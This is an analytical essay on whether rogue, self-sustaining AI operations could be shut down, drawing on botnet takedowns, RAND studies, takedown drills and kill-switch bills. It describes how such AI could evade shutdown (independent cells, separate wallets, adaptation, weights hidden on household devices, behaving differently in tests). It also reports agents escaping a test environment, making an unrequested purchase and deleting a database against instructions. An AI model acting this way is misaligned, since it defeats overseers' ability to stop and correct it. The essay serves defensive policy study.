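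The researchers think defenders have the best chance of ending an operation before it spreads across several countries and cloud companies. After that, defenders may only be able to slow it down and make it more expensive to run. Spreading also scatters the evidence, so one cloud company might see an odd pattern of rentals while a payment company sees a few unusual transfers, and neither would have enough to recognise the operation. The researchers therefore want AI developers, cloud companies and governments to share signs of suspicious agents, as security companies already do with malware.

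The advice to act early conflicts with the usual practice against botnets, which is to find every control point first. Waiting is affordable when the target changes slowly, but an AI operation might not. Suppose it began on five machines and doubled every week. After eight weeks of investigation, the defenders would face

5 × 2^8 = 1,280 machines

If an immediate takedown missed one of the original five machines, the operation would need a little over two weeks to return to its starting size. Defenders could repeat such a takedown many times before falling as far behind as they would by waiting two months. This favours acting early against anything that grows so quickly, provided the surviving machine doesn't become much harder to find. Patience would make more sense against an operation that doubled only once a year, as it did against Emotet.

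The researchers extrapolated from past progress and suggested that such agents might be feasible between 2028 and 2030. Their estimate now looks late for at least some of the abilities these agents would need. Four months after the estimate, OpenAI's agents kept up an attack for several days and got into a technology company's working systems. But OpenAI's agents did not have to pay for their own computers or hide from a company trying to switch them off.

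### Could anyone shut all of it down?

AI safety researchers have argued online about whether people could completely shut down rogue AIs of roughly human ability. The optimists accept that stopping an AI from making money through crime may be hard, but think stopping it from spending that money on processors would be relatively easy. They also argue that an operation becomes easier to detect as it does more work, and that it would have far fewer processors than the leading AI companies, so it would struggle to keep up with the systems those companies could use against it.

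Their opponents think buying or renting processors would be the easy part. One participant reported renting three servers the week before, each with eight high-end processors, without any identity check. If some countries tightened their rules, others might keep theirs loose to attract business. The operation could also split into dozens or hundreds of cells, each with its own security methods, so that finding one would not reveal the others. The opponents point out that governments have rarely eliminated hacker networks and insurgent groups completely, even with great effort.

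The two sides disagree less than this suggests. The researchers who doubt that a complete shutdown is possible accept that governments could keep rogue AIs away from most of the world's processors. They also don't claim that the survivors could take over the world or even do serious damage. Much of the dispute is about whether a small number of survivors would matter.

A calculation shows why "fully" is such a demanding standard. If there were 100 independent cells and defenders had a 99% chance of finding each, they would miss one on average. Their chance of finding all of them would be

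0.99^100 ≈ 0.37

The operation would have lost 99% of its capacity, but in nearly two out of three cases at least one cell would survive. If the survivors then doubled every month, a single cell would become more than 100 in seven months.

The cells may be less independent than this assumes. If they all ran the same model, they would likely make the same mistakes, and one mistake could expose many of them, as the copied key exposed Kimwolf's servers. Cells that never communicated would avoid some of this risk, but they could not warn one another or share money.

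On balance, the botnet record suggests that complete removal is unlikely but that the damage can be limited. Conficker survived years of sinkholing, but it had stopped doing anything for its makers. A surviving AI cell would be more worrying if it could still earn money and grow, which would depend largely on how well cloud companies checked their customers by then.

### Last-resort options

If ordinary takedown methods failed against a system that threatened a catastrophe, governments might consider shutting down infrastructure that everyone uses. Gruetzemacher proposes matching the response to the danger. The mildest measures are closer monitoring and isolating particular systems. More serious incidents would justify shutting down parts of the network or denying access to data centres. In the most extreme cases, governments would cut off power and halt industrial production, accepting terrible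 damage to prevent something worse.

Gruetzemacher also distinguishes containing an AI from eliminating it. Cutting the power might stop every running instance, but dormant copies could remain on disks and start again when the power came back. Governments would have to find those copies during the blackout, while hospitals and food suppliers were struggling to operate. Gruetzemacher argues for preparing food, medicine and power supplies in advance, partly because leaders would be more willing to order a shutdown if they expected people to survive it.

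RAND, an American think tank, has examined three options in more detail. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) considers measures that one country could in principle take alone and at short notice against a rogue AI that has spread around the world and poses an imminent, catastrophic threat. Vermeer told Vox's *How to kill a rogue AI* that he took up the problem because people kept suggesting wild options as if they were workable.

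Releasing another AI, built only to hunt down the rogue system or take over the computers it needs, would probably cause the least collateral damage of any option. This second AI would have to spread through other people's machines, so it would raise the same objections as police clean-ups of botnets, but on a far larger scale. The rogue AI might also turn it to its own advantage, as 112.ua's *How to kill a rogue AI* notes, and people would then have a second system to stop.

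Governments could instead try to shut down the internet, for example by making the largest carriers stop sharing the routing information other networks need to reach them, which would be null-routing on a global scale. A shutdown might prevent the AI from spreading further or coordinating its copies, though copies that could work without a connection would keep running. However, the internet has so many cables and alternative routes that a complete shutdown may be practically impossible. A partial one would still interrupt payments, deliveries and medical services, and defenders would lose much of their ability to coordinate.

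The most destructive option is to explode nuclear weapons high in the atmosphere, creating an electromagnetic pulse that damages electronics and power grids over a wide area. An American nuclear test above the Pacific in 1962 disrupted street lighting in Hawaii, well over a thousand kilometres away. Covering the world would take many explosions, and other nuclear powers might mistake them for an attack and retaliate. *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI?* (Deep News, 2025) reports that the study found none of the three options could reliably stop a global rogue AI.

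## Is resilience the mark of danger? The argument premise by premise

Governments would turn to the options in Vermeer's study only after every cheaper way of stopping an AI had failed. Many people would call a system dangerous for exactly that reason, however many copies of it were running. The argument for this view has four premises:

1. Ordinary AI services run many copies, so copy count does not separate dangerous operations from ordinary ones.
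2. What makes a self-sustaining operation specially dangerous is that the people entitled to stop it cannot do so at acceptable cost.
3. Resilience to takedown measures this difficulty.
4. People can judge resilience in advance.

If all four premises hold, resilience is a better marker of danger than the number of copies. The fourth premise depends on what tests can show, which the next section discusses. There are serious objections to each of the other three.

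### When more copies make an operation harder to stop

The first premise is easy to support. Suppose a regulator flagged every AI operation with more than 1,000 instances, and of the 5,000 operations flagged, five had escaped their owners' control. Then 99.9% of the flags would be false alarms, and the regulator would still miss any escaped operation with only 50 instances.

However, copies can themselves be a source of resilience. Qu and colleagues' condition for survival, which compares rates of gain and loss, leaves out the number of instances already running. But in their account each new instance can also reproduce, which brings the number back in. Suppose each copy starts b new copies a day and defenders can remove at most D copies a day. An operation with n copies then grows if

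b × n > D, or n > D / b

If each copy starts a new one every 20 days (b = 0.05) and defenders can remove ten a day, the threshold is 200 copies. An operation with 150 copies would shrink and one with 300 would grow, even with the same software and defenders.

This calculation assumes that defenders remove copies one at a time, but the most effective takedowns have not worked that way. When defenders corrupted the peer lists of Gameover Zeus, they cut off more than two million machines, according to CrowdStrike. The large number of machines gave the botnet little protection because they all followed the same protocol.

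AI copies could have a similar weakness in their finances. Qu and colleagues describe three arrangements. Each copy could have its own cryptocurrency wallet, all the copies could share one with their developer, or each could keep a private wallet and pay a kind of tax into a shared one. They expect the two arrangements with a shared wallet to appear first because those let the developer profit. If 10,000 copies relied on one shared wallet, anyone who held its key could leave all of them unable to pay their bills. Ten copies with separate wallets would not have this problem.

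The first premise therefore holds, with a qualification. Extra copies add resilience to the extent that they can fail separately, and counting them doesn't show whether they can. But once investigators know that no single action will stop an operation, the number of copies is a useful guide to how much work stopping it will take.

Botnets show that copy count and resilience can occur in any combination. AI operations could too, although the hard-to-stop examples are still hypothetical.

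| | Easier to stop | Harder to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer copies | Cyclops Blink, with thousands of devices, which the FBI cut off by cleaning a small group of them. AI example: one agent using one company account | Sality in 2026, with about 15,000 active machines and no central server. AI example: one agent on a forgotten server that nobody has found |
| Many copies | The Dutch botnet of 17 million devices, which relied on 200 servers. AI example: a commercial chatbot | Gameover Zeus, with more than two million machines, a peer-to-peer network and backup domains. AI example: thousands of self-funding agents with separate wallets |

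The labels are relative, since stopping even Cyclops Blink took a court warrant and a good deal of technical work. Four examples also can't show how common each combination is. But the two botnets on the right differed greatly in the harm they did. Gameover Zeus stole from bank accounts, while Sality carried out fairly small thefts in its last years.

### Harm before a takedown, and 23 years without much of it

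Under the second premise, an operation is dangerous because it is hard to stop, but some attacks end before anyone could stop the operation behind them. The Hacker News (2026) reported that the record flood of traffic from Aisuru and Kimwolf in November 2025 lasted 35 seconds. Cloudflare blocked it automatically, but other attacks caused brief, repeated outages at companies that host servers for the game Minecraft (Krebs on Security, 2025). Nobody can carry out a takedown in 35 seconds, so a less resilient botnet could have done the same damage in that time.

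The total harm from an operation can be written as

H = A + r × T

where A is the harm it does before anyone can respond, r is the harm it does per day after that, and T is the number of days until somebody stops it. Resilience increases only T.

Most of Aisuru's harm belongs in the second term. Krebs on Security (2026) dates the botnet to late 2024 and its first record-breaking attacks to mid-2025, but authorities did not seize its servers until March 2026. By then its operators had issued more than 200,000 attack commands. Each attack may have been short, but they could order so many only because the botnet had been running for more than a year. Aisuru is therefore a weaker counterexample than it first appears.

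A better counterexample would be a system that does its worst harm in a single act. *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between how hard it is to prevent an AI from doing further harm and how hard it is to interrupt a harmful process it has already started. An AI that helped someone release a dangerous virus might be easy to switch off, but switching it off would not end the epidemic. Resilience to takedown would therefore be almost useless as a warning of that kind of danger.

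Sality has the opposite pattern, with a very large T and a small r. The program it mainly installed during its last eight years stole at least $150,000, or about $51 a day. The Justice Department says some victims of Aisuru and the three botnets seized with it lost tens of thousands of dollars. One victim's loss of $20,000 would exceed what Sality's program stole in an average year. The estimate leaves out the spam and stolen passwords from Sality's other programs, so Sality's total harm was larger. But nothing suggests that a botnet becomes very harmful just by lasting 23 years.

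One defence of the premise is that an operation that keeps running can become more harmful at any time. In September 2023, Sality's operator used it to flood a Russian cryptocurrency exchange with traffic. CrowdStrike found that the operator had compiled the attack program seconds before uploading it, and suspected a personal grievance. A director of the Shadowserver Foundation told Reuters that the infected machines could still give attackers a way into organisations, according to The Record. Even so, 15,000 machines could not have produced floods on Aisuru's scale, whatever the operator wanted.

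An AI operation might become more capable than a botnet could. If it used open-weight models, it could switch to a better model whenever one came out and gain abilities it lacked when defenders first assessed it. A harmless operation that nobody can stop is therefore more worrying if it runs on AI than if it runs on a 20-year-old protocol.

The chart in Stix and colleagues' literature review can't show whether harms that are harder to interrupt are also worse. The researchers examined 130 works and found 40 scenarios in which people lose control of an AI, 12 of them concrete enough to assign a cost. They plotted the severity of the harm in these 12 against the difficulty of interrupting it. But they lacked separate data for difficulty, so they used the same cost estimate for both axes, and the points were bound to fall on a diagonal line.

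The second premise is therefore too strong. Resilience increases the harm an operation does over time only if the operation is harmful to begin with.

### Networks that are hard to stop and legal to run

Resilience alone does not mark a system as dangerous. Bitcoin, Tor and BitTorrent all keep working when individual machines drop out, and no single company can switch any of them off. People have used all three to commit crimes, but running the software is legal in many countries.

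The word "entitled" in the second premise avoids this result. Where running Tor is legal, nobody has a general right to shut it down, so its resilience doesn't prevent anyone from exercising one. But a government that bans Tor would claim to be entitled to stop it, and could use the same premise to call it dangerous. People have to decide who should have the power to stop a system before its resilience can count against it, and they can't decide that by measuring resilience.

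The same problem would arise with a self-sustaining AI that earned its money honestly. An agent that translated documents, paid for its servers and broke no laws would resemble Bitcoin more than a botnet. It could still become harmful later. Qu and colleagues warn that an agent trying to maximise its income might find that illegal work pays better, even if its developer never intended it to break the law.

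One of their proposals would clarify who is entitled to stop such an agent. The law could treat it as a separate entity for limited purposes, so that a court could fine it, order it to stop, or require it to carry insurance. They would also keep developers liable, because otherwise people could use agents to escape responsibility for harm. But a court order would have little effect on an agent whose money and machines were out of the court's reach. Resilience would then matter even for an agent that began lawfully, because it would determine whether anyone could enforce the law if the agent's behaviour changed.

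### Resilience against which defenders?

An operation's resilience depends partly on the defenders, although the third premise treats it as something one can measure in the operation alone. Sality was extremely hard to stop for years, then lost contact with its machines in a single takedown, even though its protocol had not changed. Europol traced the police work behind the takedown back to 2017, according to CyberScoop, and CrowdStrike had learned enough about the protocol to use it against the network. Someone assessing Sality's resilience in 2016 would have reached a different conclusion from someone assessing it in August 2026, though the software was almost identical.

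Some operations are hard to stop because of where their operators live. DanaBot, malware that its developers have rented to other criminals since 2018, came from a group based in Russia. CrowdStrike found no public evidence that the Russian authorities had taken legal action against the group. The authorities were well able to act but apparently chose not to. The operation would have been much easier to stop if the same people and servers had been in the Netherlands.

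Gruetzemacher similarly argues that, in some situations, defenders could make regaining control of an AI very costly rather than impossible, without changing the AI at all. They could install switches that let people physically shut down energy infrastructure, or require hardware-enforced cryptographic approval before autonomous machines can act. These preparations would make the same rogue AI less resilient.

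This objection is weaker than it looks. Flood risk depends on the height of the levees as well as the river, and engineers can still measure it if they specify both. A statement about resilience could likewise specify the defenders, their budget and how long they have. "One hosting company can't stop this within a day" is a precise claim, and it can be true of an operation that ten companies and two police forces could stop in a week. Such a statement goes out of date when either side improves.

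A harder problem for the third premise is that some systems would be harmful to stop even if they were easy to take down. Suppose a country came to rely on an AI to run its payment system. The operator might have a working off switch but not dare to use it, because shops could not take money while the system was down. Gruetzemacher lists this sort of overdependence as a way for people to lose control by accident. A test of resilience to takedown would rate the system as trivially easy to stop, although stopping it would not be possible "at acceptable cost". Resilience to takedown therefore measures only part of what the second premise describes. It is a better measure for self-sustaining operations, because fewer people are likely to depend on them, but if one became popular, both its resilience and people's dependence on it could protect it.

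### Two definitions that already include resilience

Researchers include resilience in their definitions of two concepts close to the one in the claim. Qu and colleagues define a "self-sovereign agent" as one that can work without human oversight, obtain and spend its own resources, adapt its behaviour to changing conditions, and move or copy itself. The ability to move or copy itself makes it "practically difficult" for any single actor to shut the agent down.

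They describe four levels on the way to such an agent:

- At Level 1, a human sponsor pays for the agent and can stop it by ending the program or cancelling its passwords.
- At Level 2, the agent earns enough to cover its costs but still depends on a particular host or account. Shutting down that one instance can stop it, however much money it has.
- At Level 3, it can start copies of itself elsewhere and continue from them.
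- At Level 4, it can also adapt its methods and code when circumstances change.

This definition can't prove that resilience marks the dangerous cases, because it makes every self-sovereign agent resilient, whether harmful or harmless. But the claim is about self-sustaining operations, which need only reach Level 2, so it isn't true by definition. The claim is roughly that moving from Level 2 to Level 3 matters more than any increase in the number of copies. This is plausible because a thousand Level 2 agents at one hosting company would all stop if the company closed their accounts, whereas a single Level 3 agent might already have prepared a copy elsewhere.

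The *International AI Safety Report* uses a stricter test than Qu and colleagues, who ask whether a single actor could shut the agent down. Bengio and colleagues reserve the term "loss of control" for cases in which nobody controls an AI system any longer and regaining control would be "extremely costly or impossible" for anyone. The definition sets no minimum number of copies, so one such system is enough.

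These definitions would classify many cases differently. Suppose an agent has spread across three cloud companies. None of them can stop it alone, but all three together could do so within a week if a court ordered them to. This agent has the persistence that Qu and colleagues require, but it probably falls short of loss of control because recovery would be neither impossible nor extremely costly. Now suppose an AI has taken over part of an electricity grid and engineers can't remove it without long blackouts. That could be loss of control, but if the AI had never earned any money, it would not be a self-sovereign agent.

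The Safety Report's 2025 definition used the phrase "no clear path to regaining control", and Stix and colleagues noted that this left it unclear whether a difficult and expensive recovery would count. The 2026 definition includes such cases. Stix and colleagues also compared the 2025 wording with the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which refers to humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Read literally, the code could cover an AI that cheats on a test, because its user has failed to direct it, though they doubt that its drafters intended this.

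Harm is not part of the definition of a self-sovereign agent or of the Safety Report's definition of loss of control. Gruetzemacher, who adopts the Safety Report's wording, notes that even a permanent loss of control would not always lead to catastrophe. These definitions support paying attention to resilience however many copies there are, but not the stronger claim that resilience alone makes something dangerous.

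### Capability, harm and lack of authorisation

Three other properties could serve as the marker instead. The first is capability, which developers can test for before they release a model. Capability also helps determine r, the harm an operation could do each day. Grey and Segerie (2025) make an especially strong case for this marker in *The AI Risk Spectrum*. They argue that shutting down servers will no longer contain an AI that can copy itself, pay for its own computers and adapt to obstacles. They call this an existential risk, meaning one that could permanently end human control over the future. On this view, regulators should watch for these abilities rather than wait to see whether a particular operation proves hard to stop.

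The most capable models belong to ordinary companies, which can switch them off, so a regulator who flagged AI systems by capability alone, or by number of copies, would mostly find commercial services. Stix and colleagues add that researchers don't agree on which abilities an AI would need to escape control, what smaller skills make up those abilities, or how much of each would be enough. They therefore advise policymakers to focus on where people deploy an AI, what resources it can access and what they permit it to do.

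A marker based on harm would track what people want to prevent. Tor would not count as dangerous just for being well built, and Aisuru would rank far above an abandoned botnet such as Conficker. But the marker comes late, because nobody could have observed the damage from Aisuru's first record-breaking attack before the attack took place.

Harm can also be hard to measure afterwards. Cloudflare counted 251 attacks of more than one terabit per second in the third quarter of 2026, down from 805 in the second, and noted that the fall coincided with the action against Aisuru and the other botnets earlier in the year. But the seizures took place in March, before the second quarter began. Cloudflare also blocked about three times as many network-level attacks in total as a year earlier. Most were small but could still overwhelm an unprotected server. Whether harm appears to have fallen or risen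 therefore depends on whether one counts only the biggest attacks or all of them.

Lack of authorisation distinguishes botnets from Bitcoin much better than resilience does, because people choose to run Bitcoin software. It also lets defenders act early. If an AI opens an account under a stolen identity, a company can close the account without first estimating how much harm the AI might do or how many copies it has.

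But AI agents already do many unauthorised things that are easy to put right. Stix and colleagues mention OpenAI's Operator agent, which bought something for a user who had only asked it to find the cheapest option. In another case, a coding agent wiped a company's database after being explicitly told not to change anything. Neither agent was hard to stop. Stix and colleagues classify such events as "deviations", which fall far below their damage threshold of about $1.4 billion, a figure they take from American risk planning. A marker that treated these mistakes as being as dangerous as an AI evading shutdown would not be much use.

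### A narrower claim

Each of these markers flags some cases that the others would correctly leave out, which suggests combining them. The version of the claim that best survives the objections is:

*A self-sustaining AI operation is most dangerous when it can do serious harm, has no authorisation to keep running, and can resist the people entitled to stop it, especially if it adapts to their attempts.*

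Authorisation here has to mean more than the approval of whoever launched the operation. It would also include permission from the owners of the machines and accounts the operation uses, and compliance with any court order to stop. Otherwise a developer could make an agent acceptable just by releasing it on purpose.

The combined claim fits the awkward cases fairly well. Tor is resilient but authorised where the law allows it. Operator's purchase was unauthorised, but it caused little harm and was over at once. Sality was unauthorised and highly resilient, but it ranks below Gameover Zeus because it did much less damage. The number of copies still matters indirectly, since more copies can do more work and may be harder to remove, but it is no longer a marker of danger by itself.

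The reason to give adaptation extra weight is that defenders learn. Suppose an operation with a fixed design has an 80% chance of surviving the first takedown, but defenders learn from each attempt, so its chances fall to 60%, 40% and 20% in the next three. Another operation is easier to stop at first, with a 60% chance of survival, but it adapts well enough to keep that chance constant. Their chances of surviving all four attempts are

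fixed design: 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.2 ≈ 0.04

adaptive design: 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.13

The fixed operation looks more resilient after the first two attempts, but the adaptive one is ahead from the third. The numbers are invented, and the fixed design could stay ahead for longer if defenders learned more slowly.

Kelihos, the spam botnet, is the closest real example of the adaptive kind. CrowdStrike's *Farewell to Kelihos and ZOMBIE SPIDER* recounts that Kelihos appeared in December 2010, three months after researchers had neutralised its predecessor, Waledac. Defenders took it over several times, and each time its operators rebuilt it more robustly. The fifth and last generation ran from the summer of 2013 until April 2017 and had an estimated 40,000 machines. By contrast, nobody could repair the weaknesses in Sality's protocol, so its operator could not respond once defenders had learned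 to exploit them.

Sality lasted longer, though. Its peer-to-peer network ran for about 18 years with almost no adaptation, compared with a little over six years for Kelihos. The comparison is uneven, because defenders attacked Kelihos repeatedly, while Sality faced no comparable takeover until the one that ended it. But it shows that giving adaptation extra weight makes sense only where defenders keep trying. A robust fixed design may be enough against defenders who try once and move on.

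Gruetzemacher's proposals for responding to AI incidents depend on the same distinction. When people lose control by accident, for example because several AI systems have begun to compete for electricity, disconnecting the systems from each other should end the problem. Gruetzemacher therefore suggests automatic circuit breakers, like those that halt trading on a stock exchange. An AI that deliberately resists would adapt to such a fixed response, so defenders would need a planned series of increasingly severe measures.

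An AI operation might also become more resilient without working out why its copies had failed. Grey and Segerie argue that copies which avoid detection or earn more money will tend to replace the others. If the copies differed in their instructions or code, a partial takedown could remove the ones easiest to find and leave the rest to multiply. Copy count would again contribute to resilience, because a larger number of varied copies would make it more likely that at least one survived any given method of attack.

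The narrower claim leaves out some serious dangers. It doesn't cover an AI that does irreversible damage in its first hour and is then easy to switch off, or one that a criminal gang controls and pays for. The gang's AI might be just as harmful, and Russian police might also leave it alone. The original claim left out both cases too, because it concerned only operations that sustain themselves. A government that used resilience as its only marker of danger would need other rules for both.

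## How resilience could be tested and written into a rule

The fourth premise is that people can judge an operation's resilience before they need to stop it. Botnet researchers have done this with some success. A year before the takedown of Gameover Zeus, for example, Rossow and colleagues correctly identified what it would require. But they were studying a botnet that had already been built, while a regulator deciding whether to allow an AI system would want an answer before its release.

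Regulators could get an earlier answer from a drill in which defenders attack a copy of the system in a closed environment. They could also use a checklist of features they can observe without attacking anything.

### Rehearsing a takedown

*The case for in-the-lab botnet experimentation* (Calvet, Davis and colleagues, 2010) describes a drill on Waledac, the spam botnet that came before Kelihos. The researchers rebuilt it with nearly 3,000 virtual machines on a cluster of 98 computers that had no connection to the internet. Waledac's spam-sending machines received their orders through other infected machines, called repeaters. The researchers added fake repeaters that led to their own harmless control server. The botnet had been sending about 13,200 messages a minute, and the attack fully disrupted it within an hour.

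The researchers ran the attack three times at each of three settings, and this showed them things that a single attempt on the real botnet might not have. Partway through, spam rose above its normal level because the real control server had fewer machines to serve and answered them faster. Someone who measured spam only then would have concluded that the takedown had backfired. Targeting 25 repeaters worked about as well as targeting 200, because the larger attack overloaded the researchers' own server, and some machines gave up on it and fetched a clean list of repeaters.

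In *A General-purpose Laboratory for Large-scale Botnet Experiments* (2013), Barabosch, Eschweiler and colleagues also simulated a large-scale takedown of a botnet called Citadel.

Calvet and colleagues acknowledged that nobody in their experiment played the operator, who might have noticed the attack and responded. They suggested adding a person in that role. This omission would matter less in a test of a self-sustaining AI operation, because the AI does the operator's job and would itself be in the laboratory.

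### An invented example

Suppose a regulator tests two AI operations, A and B, in a closed network with simulated cloud companies, email accounts and payment services. Each operation normally completes 1,000 small jobs an hour. Defenders switch off half of each operation's servers, close its main cloud account and block the channel its agents use to communicate. They record how long the operation takes to recover and what share of its output it regains. Then they leave its memory and files alone, restore everything else and repeat the same takedown.

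All the numbers here are invented. The last column uses the formula for output after a takedown, s × (W − T) / W, with a 24-hour window.

| | Time to recovery | Share regained | Output over 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, first takedown | 6 hours | 90% | 68% |
| A, second takedown | 6 hours | 90% | 68% |
| B, first takedown | 8 hours | 45% | 30% |
| B, second takedown | 2 hours | 85% | 78% |

After one round, A looks more than twice as resilient as B. The second round shows that A has only built-in recovery, while B has adapted, so a regulator who ran only one round would have mistakenly worried about A instead of B.

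A could even be an ordinary commercial service. Engineers build cloud services to survive server failures, so a well-made one would do very well in this drill and set off a false alarm. To tell the difference, the regulator could add a test in which the owner orders the whole operation to stop and the defenders time how long the last instance keeps running. A commercial service should stop within minutes. An operation that continued, or that had no owner to give the order, would be a much greater concern.

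### How a drill can mislead

A drill can also miss a resilient operation. If an operation had a one-in-four chance of surviving each takedown, it would be shut down in all of three drills 42% of the time (0.75^3 ≈ 0.42) and in all of ten drills about 6% of the time. Three runs were enough for Calvet and colleagues to measure average spam output, but three drills would be too few to rule out that an operation sometimes survives.

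The closed network also leaves out much of what helps real operations recover. Emotet, for example, came back through Trickbot, another criminal group's botnet, which a laboratory copy of Emotet would not have contained. An AI might also recognise the test and, if it wanted to seem easy to stop, not try to recover. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) warn in the RAND report *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* that models may operate differently in test environments.

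A drill might also teach the AI to survive takedowns. If the developer used records of the drill as training data, later versions could learn which responses worked. OpenAI suspected something similar of the agents in the Hugging Face incident. Calvet and colleagues wiped their virtual machines between experiments so that one couldn't affect the next. A regulator could also wipe the AI's memory, but only after the final round, because an agent that forgets the first takedown can't show whether it would adapt to the second. The regulator would also have to keep the records away from anyone training a model.

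The laboratory has to be secure. Calvet and colleagues kept their cluster behind reinforced doors and physically disconnected from other networks. OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face from a test environment that OpenAI had believed was isolated. A takedown drill would give agents more reason to try to escape.

### A checklist of features

Drills work only for systems that somebody submits for testing. A person who builds a self-funding agent from an open-weight model is unlikely to volunteer it. For these cases, investigators could ask three questions:

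| | Can one party stop all of it? | Does it re-create itself after removal? | Does a responsible sponsor answer for it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial cloud service | Yes, its owner | Yes, when a server fails | Yes |
| Bitcoin | No | Only if people restart it | No |
| Sality before August 2026 | No | Yes, by reinfecting machines | No |
| Self-funding agent at one hosting company | Yes, the host | No | Perhaps not |
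| Self-funding agent with copies at several hosts | No | Yes | Perhaps not |

Requiring the worrying answer to all three questions avoids two false alarms. A test based only on whether a system re-creates itself would flag every well-engineered cloud service, and one based only on whether one party can stop it would flag Bitcoin. The combined test would still catch Sality, and it would also catch the agent with several hosts if nobody is accountable for that agent.

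The checklist is easier to fool than a drill. An operator could name a shell company as the sponsor, or a sincere sponsor could wrongly believe the off switch works. Investigators can also be wrong about who could stop an operation. Three days before the takedown, Glassworm's developer had prepared a new channel that nobody had publicly linked to the botnet. The answers can also change quickly, as they did when Kimwolf's operators moved to a blockchain directory.

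It would make sense to use the checklist to decide which operations need attention, and a drill to check a developer's claim that it can stop its own system. Used this way, they partly support the fourth premise, because people can find some kinds of resilience in advance but can't certify that an operation has none.

### Rules about copying, permission and shutdown

Most existing proposals avoid measuring resilience by forbidding something easier to define. In March 2025, the World Economic Forum (2025) published a list of possible red lines, without recommending that any become law. One was that AI systems "must not autonomously create copies of themselves". Because this wording depends only on copying, it would cover an agent that started extra instances to serve a queue of customers, but not a single agent that had locked its owner out.

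Other texts also consider whether a human gave permission. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, a campaign that began at the United Nations in September 2025 and has the support of more than 300 prominent figures, asked governments to agree on limits by the end of 2026. Its website, *Appel mondial à établir des lignes rouges pour l’IA*, includes the example of a ban on systems "capable of replicating or significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorization". The campaign credits this wording to a consensus among Chinese and American scientists, and does not endorse any particular wording itself.

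The scientists' IDAIS statement was stricter because it required human "approval and assistance", so a person would have to help with the copying as well as permit it. A developer could perhaps comply with the campaign's version by authorising all future copies on the day of release, which is how someone might launch an agent that nobody can stop.

The word "capable" is also a problem because the ban, read literally, might already cover several existing models, even if they have never copied themselves outside a laboratory. Agents built on those models made working copies of themselves in the experiments described earlier. A ban on the act of unauthorised copying would be narrower, but it would apply only after the first copy existed.

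The campaign's site also lists a "termination principle", which would forbid anyone to develop an AI that people could not shut down immediately if they lost meaningful control of it. This is much closer to resilience, and a drill could test it, but it is very demanding. Even OpenAI at first missed one version when it shut down the models behind the Hugging Face incident. No developer could meet the standard for an open-weight model that thousands of people had already downloaded.

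American bills from 2026 mostly follow the shutdown approach. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced on July 23, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order developers to slow or shut down a system that can cause catastrophic harm, according to Rep. Ted Lieu's office. FindLaw reports that the grounds for such an order would include evading a shutdown, ten or more deaths, and more than $100 million in damage.

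Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill* explains that the bill would generally cover systems developed with more than $100 million of computing power, from companies earning at least $500 million a year from them. A company that ignored an emergency order could be fined up to $20 million a day. At that rate, a company at the revenue threshold would lose a full year of that revenue in 25 days, so it would have a strong incentive to keep the switch working. But a self-sustaining operation has no such company behind it, and a small developer of open-weight models would fall below the threshold. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* adds that an AI might disable the switch or copy itself elsewhere before anyone could use it.

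Sen. Bernie Sanders has proposed banning systems with dangerous abilities such as subverting shutdown commands. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison, according to his office. An earlier bill from Senators Hawley and Blumenthal, quoted by Stix and colleagues, includes subverting shutdown in its definition of loss of control. The definition also covers an AI that "behaves contrary to its instruction or programming", which would include many ordinary mistakes.

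| Text | What it depends on | Status |
|---|---|---|
| IDAIS statement, 2024 | Copying without human approval and assistance | Scientists' recommendation |
| World Economic Forum, March 2025 | Copying | Example of a possible red line |
| Global Call, self-replication | Ability to copy without authorisation | Example of a possible red line |
| Global Call, termination principle | Ability to shut the system down | Example of a possible red line |
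| Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, 2025 | Subverting shutdown, among many other failures | Bill |
| AI Kill Switch Act, July 2026 | Developer's ability to shut the system down | Bill |
| Sanders's bill, September 2026 | Superintelligence, or abilities such as subverting shutdown | Bill |

Some proposals use none of these tests. Rep. Ro Khanna's planned Human Control Over AI Act would ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist, according to *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026). *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Sherman, 2026), which Rep. Brad Sherman proposed in June 2026, would state that the government should work with AI companies on research to control traits such as self-preservation and self-replication, but it would not prohibit anything.

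The shutdown rules fit the narrower claim best, but they mainly bind developers. A rule for self-sustaining operations could instead require whoever launches an agent to name someone who can stop every copy within a fixed time, and to prove it in a drill. Cloud companies could ask for that name before renting out large numbers of processors. Some people would lie or use companies abroad, but a host that found an unregistered agent could disconnect it without first measuring its resilience.

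### Preparing to act across borders

A rule would need people ready to enforce it in several countries at once. In July 2025, Somani and colleagues found that governments had no common framework for responding to a loss of control and no clear threshold for declaring an emergency. They recommended a shared definition, reporting requirements and regular exercises for AI developers.

RAND had already run an exercise for government decision-makers. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour sessions of a scenario called "Robot Insurgency", held from spring 2025. Participants played senior officials advising the US president. They first learned of a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, water and power systems that had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later in the scenario, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack and were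 spreading worldwide.

Participants spent much of the discussion on who was responsible. They thought an attack by China would be an act of war, while a rogue AI would require rapid cooperation with China to lock down networks. The United States could hardly prepare for a conflict over Taiwan and cooperate with China at the same time. Participants also doubted that the government could shut down selected systems without shutting down many others, and said it had not made the necessary plans. They wanted a back channel to China in place before any crisis.

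These are opinions about what would help, since the exercise did not test whether any response would work. Only 17 of the 50 participants were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts. The botnet record suggests that defenders can do a lot before they know who is responsible. Hugging Face cut off the intruders without knowing whose agents they were, and police disrupted Sality without announcing an arrest. The participants identified some measures of this kind, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised.

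Gruetzemacher's framework, from May 2026, covers what happens after officials decide to act. It separates containing the AI from removing it ("threat neutralization"), because dormant copies could restart once governments lifted the restrictions. Gruetzemacher imagines an AI that hides pieces of its weights on household devices, along with a small program that monitors the news and restarts the AI when restrictions ease.

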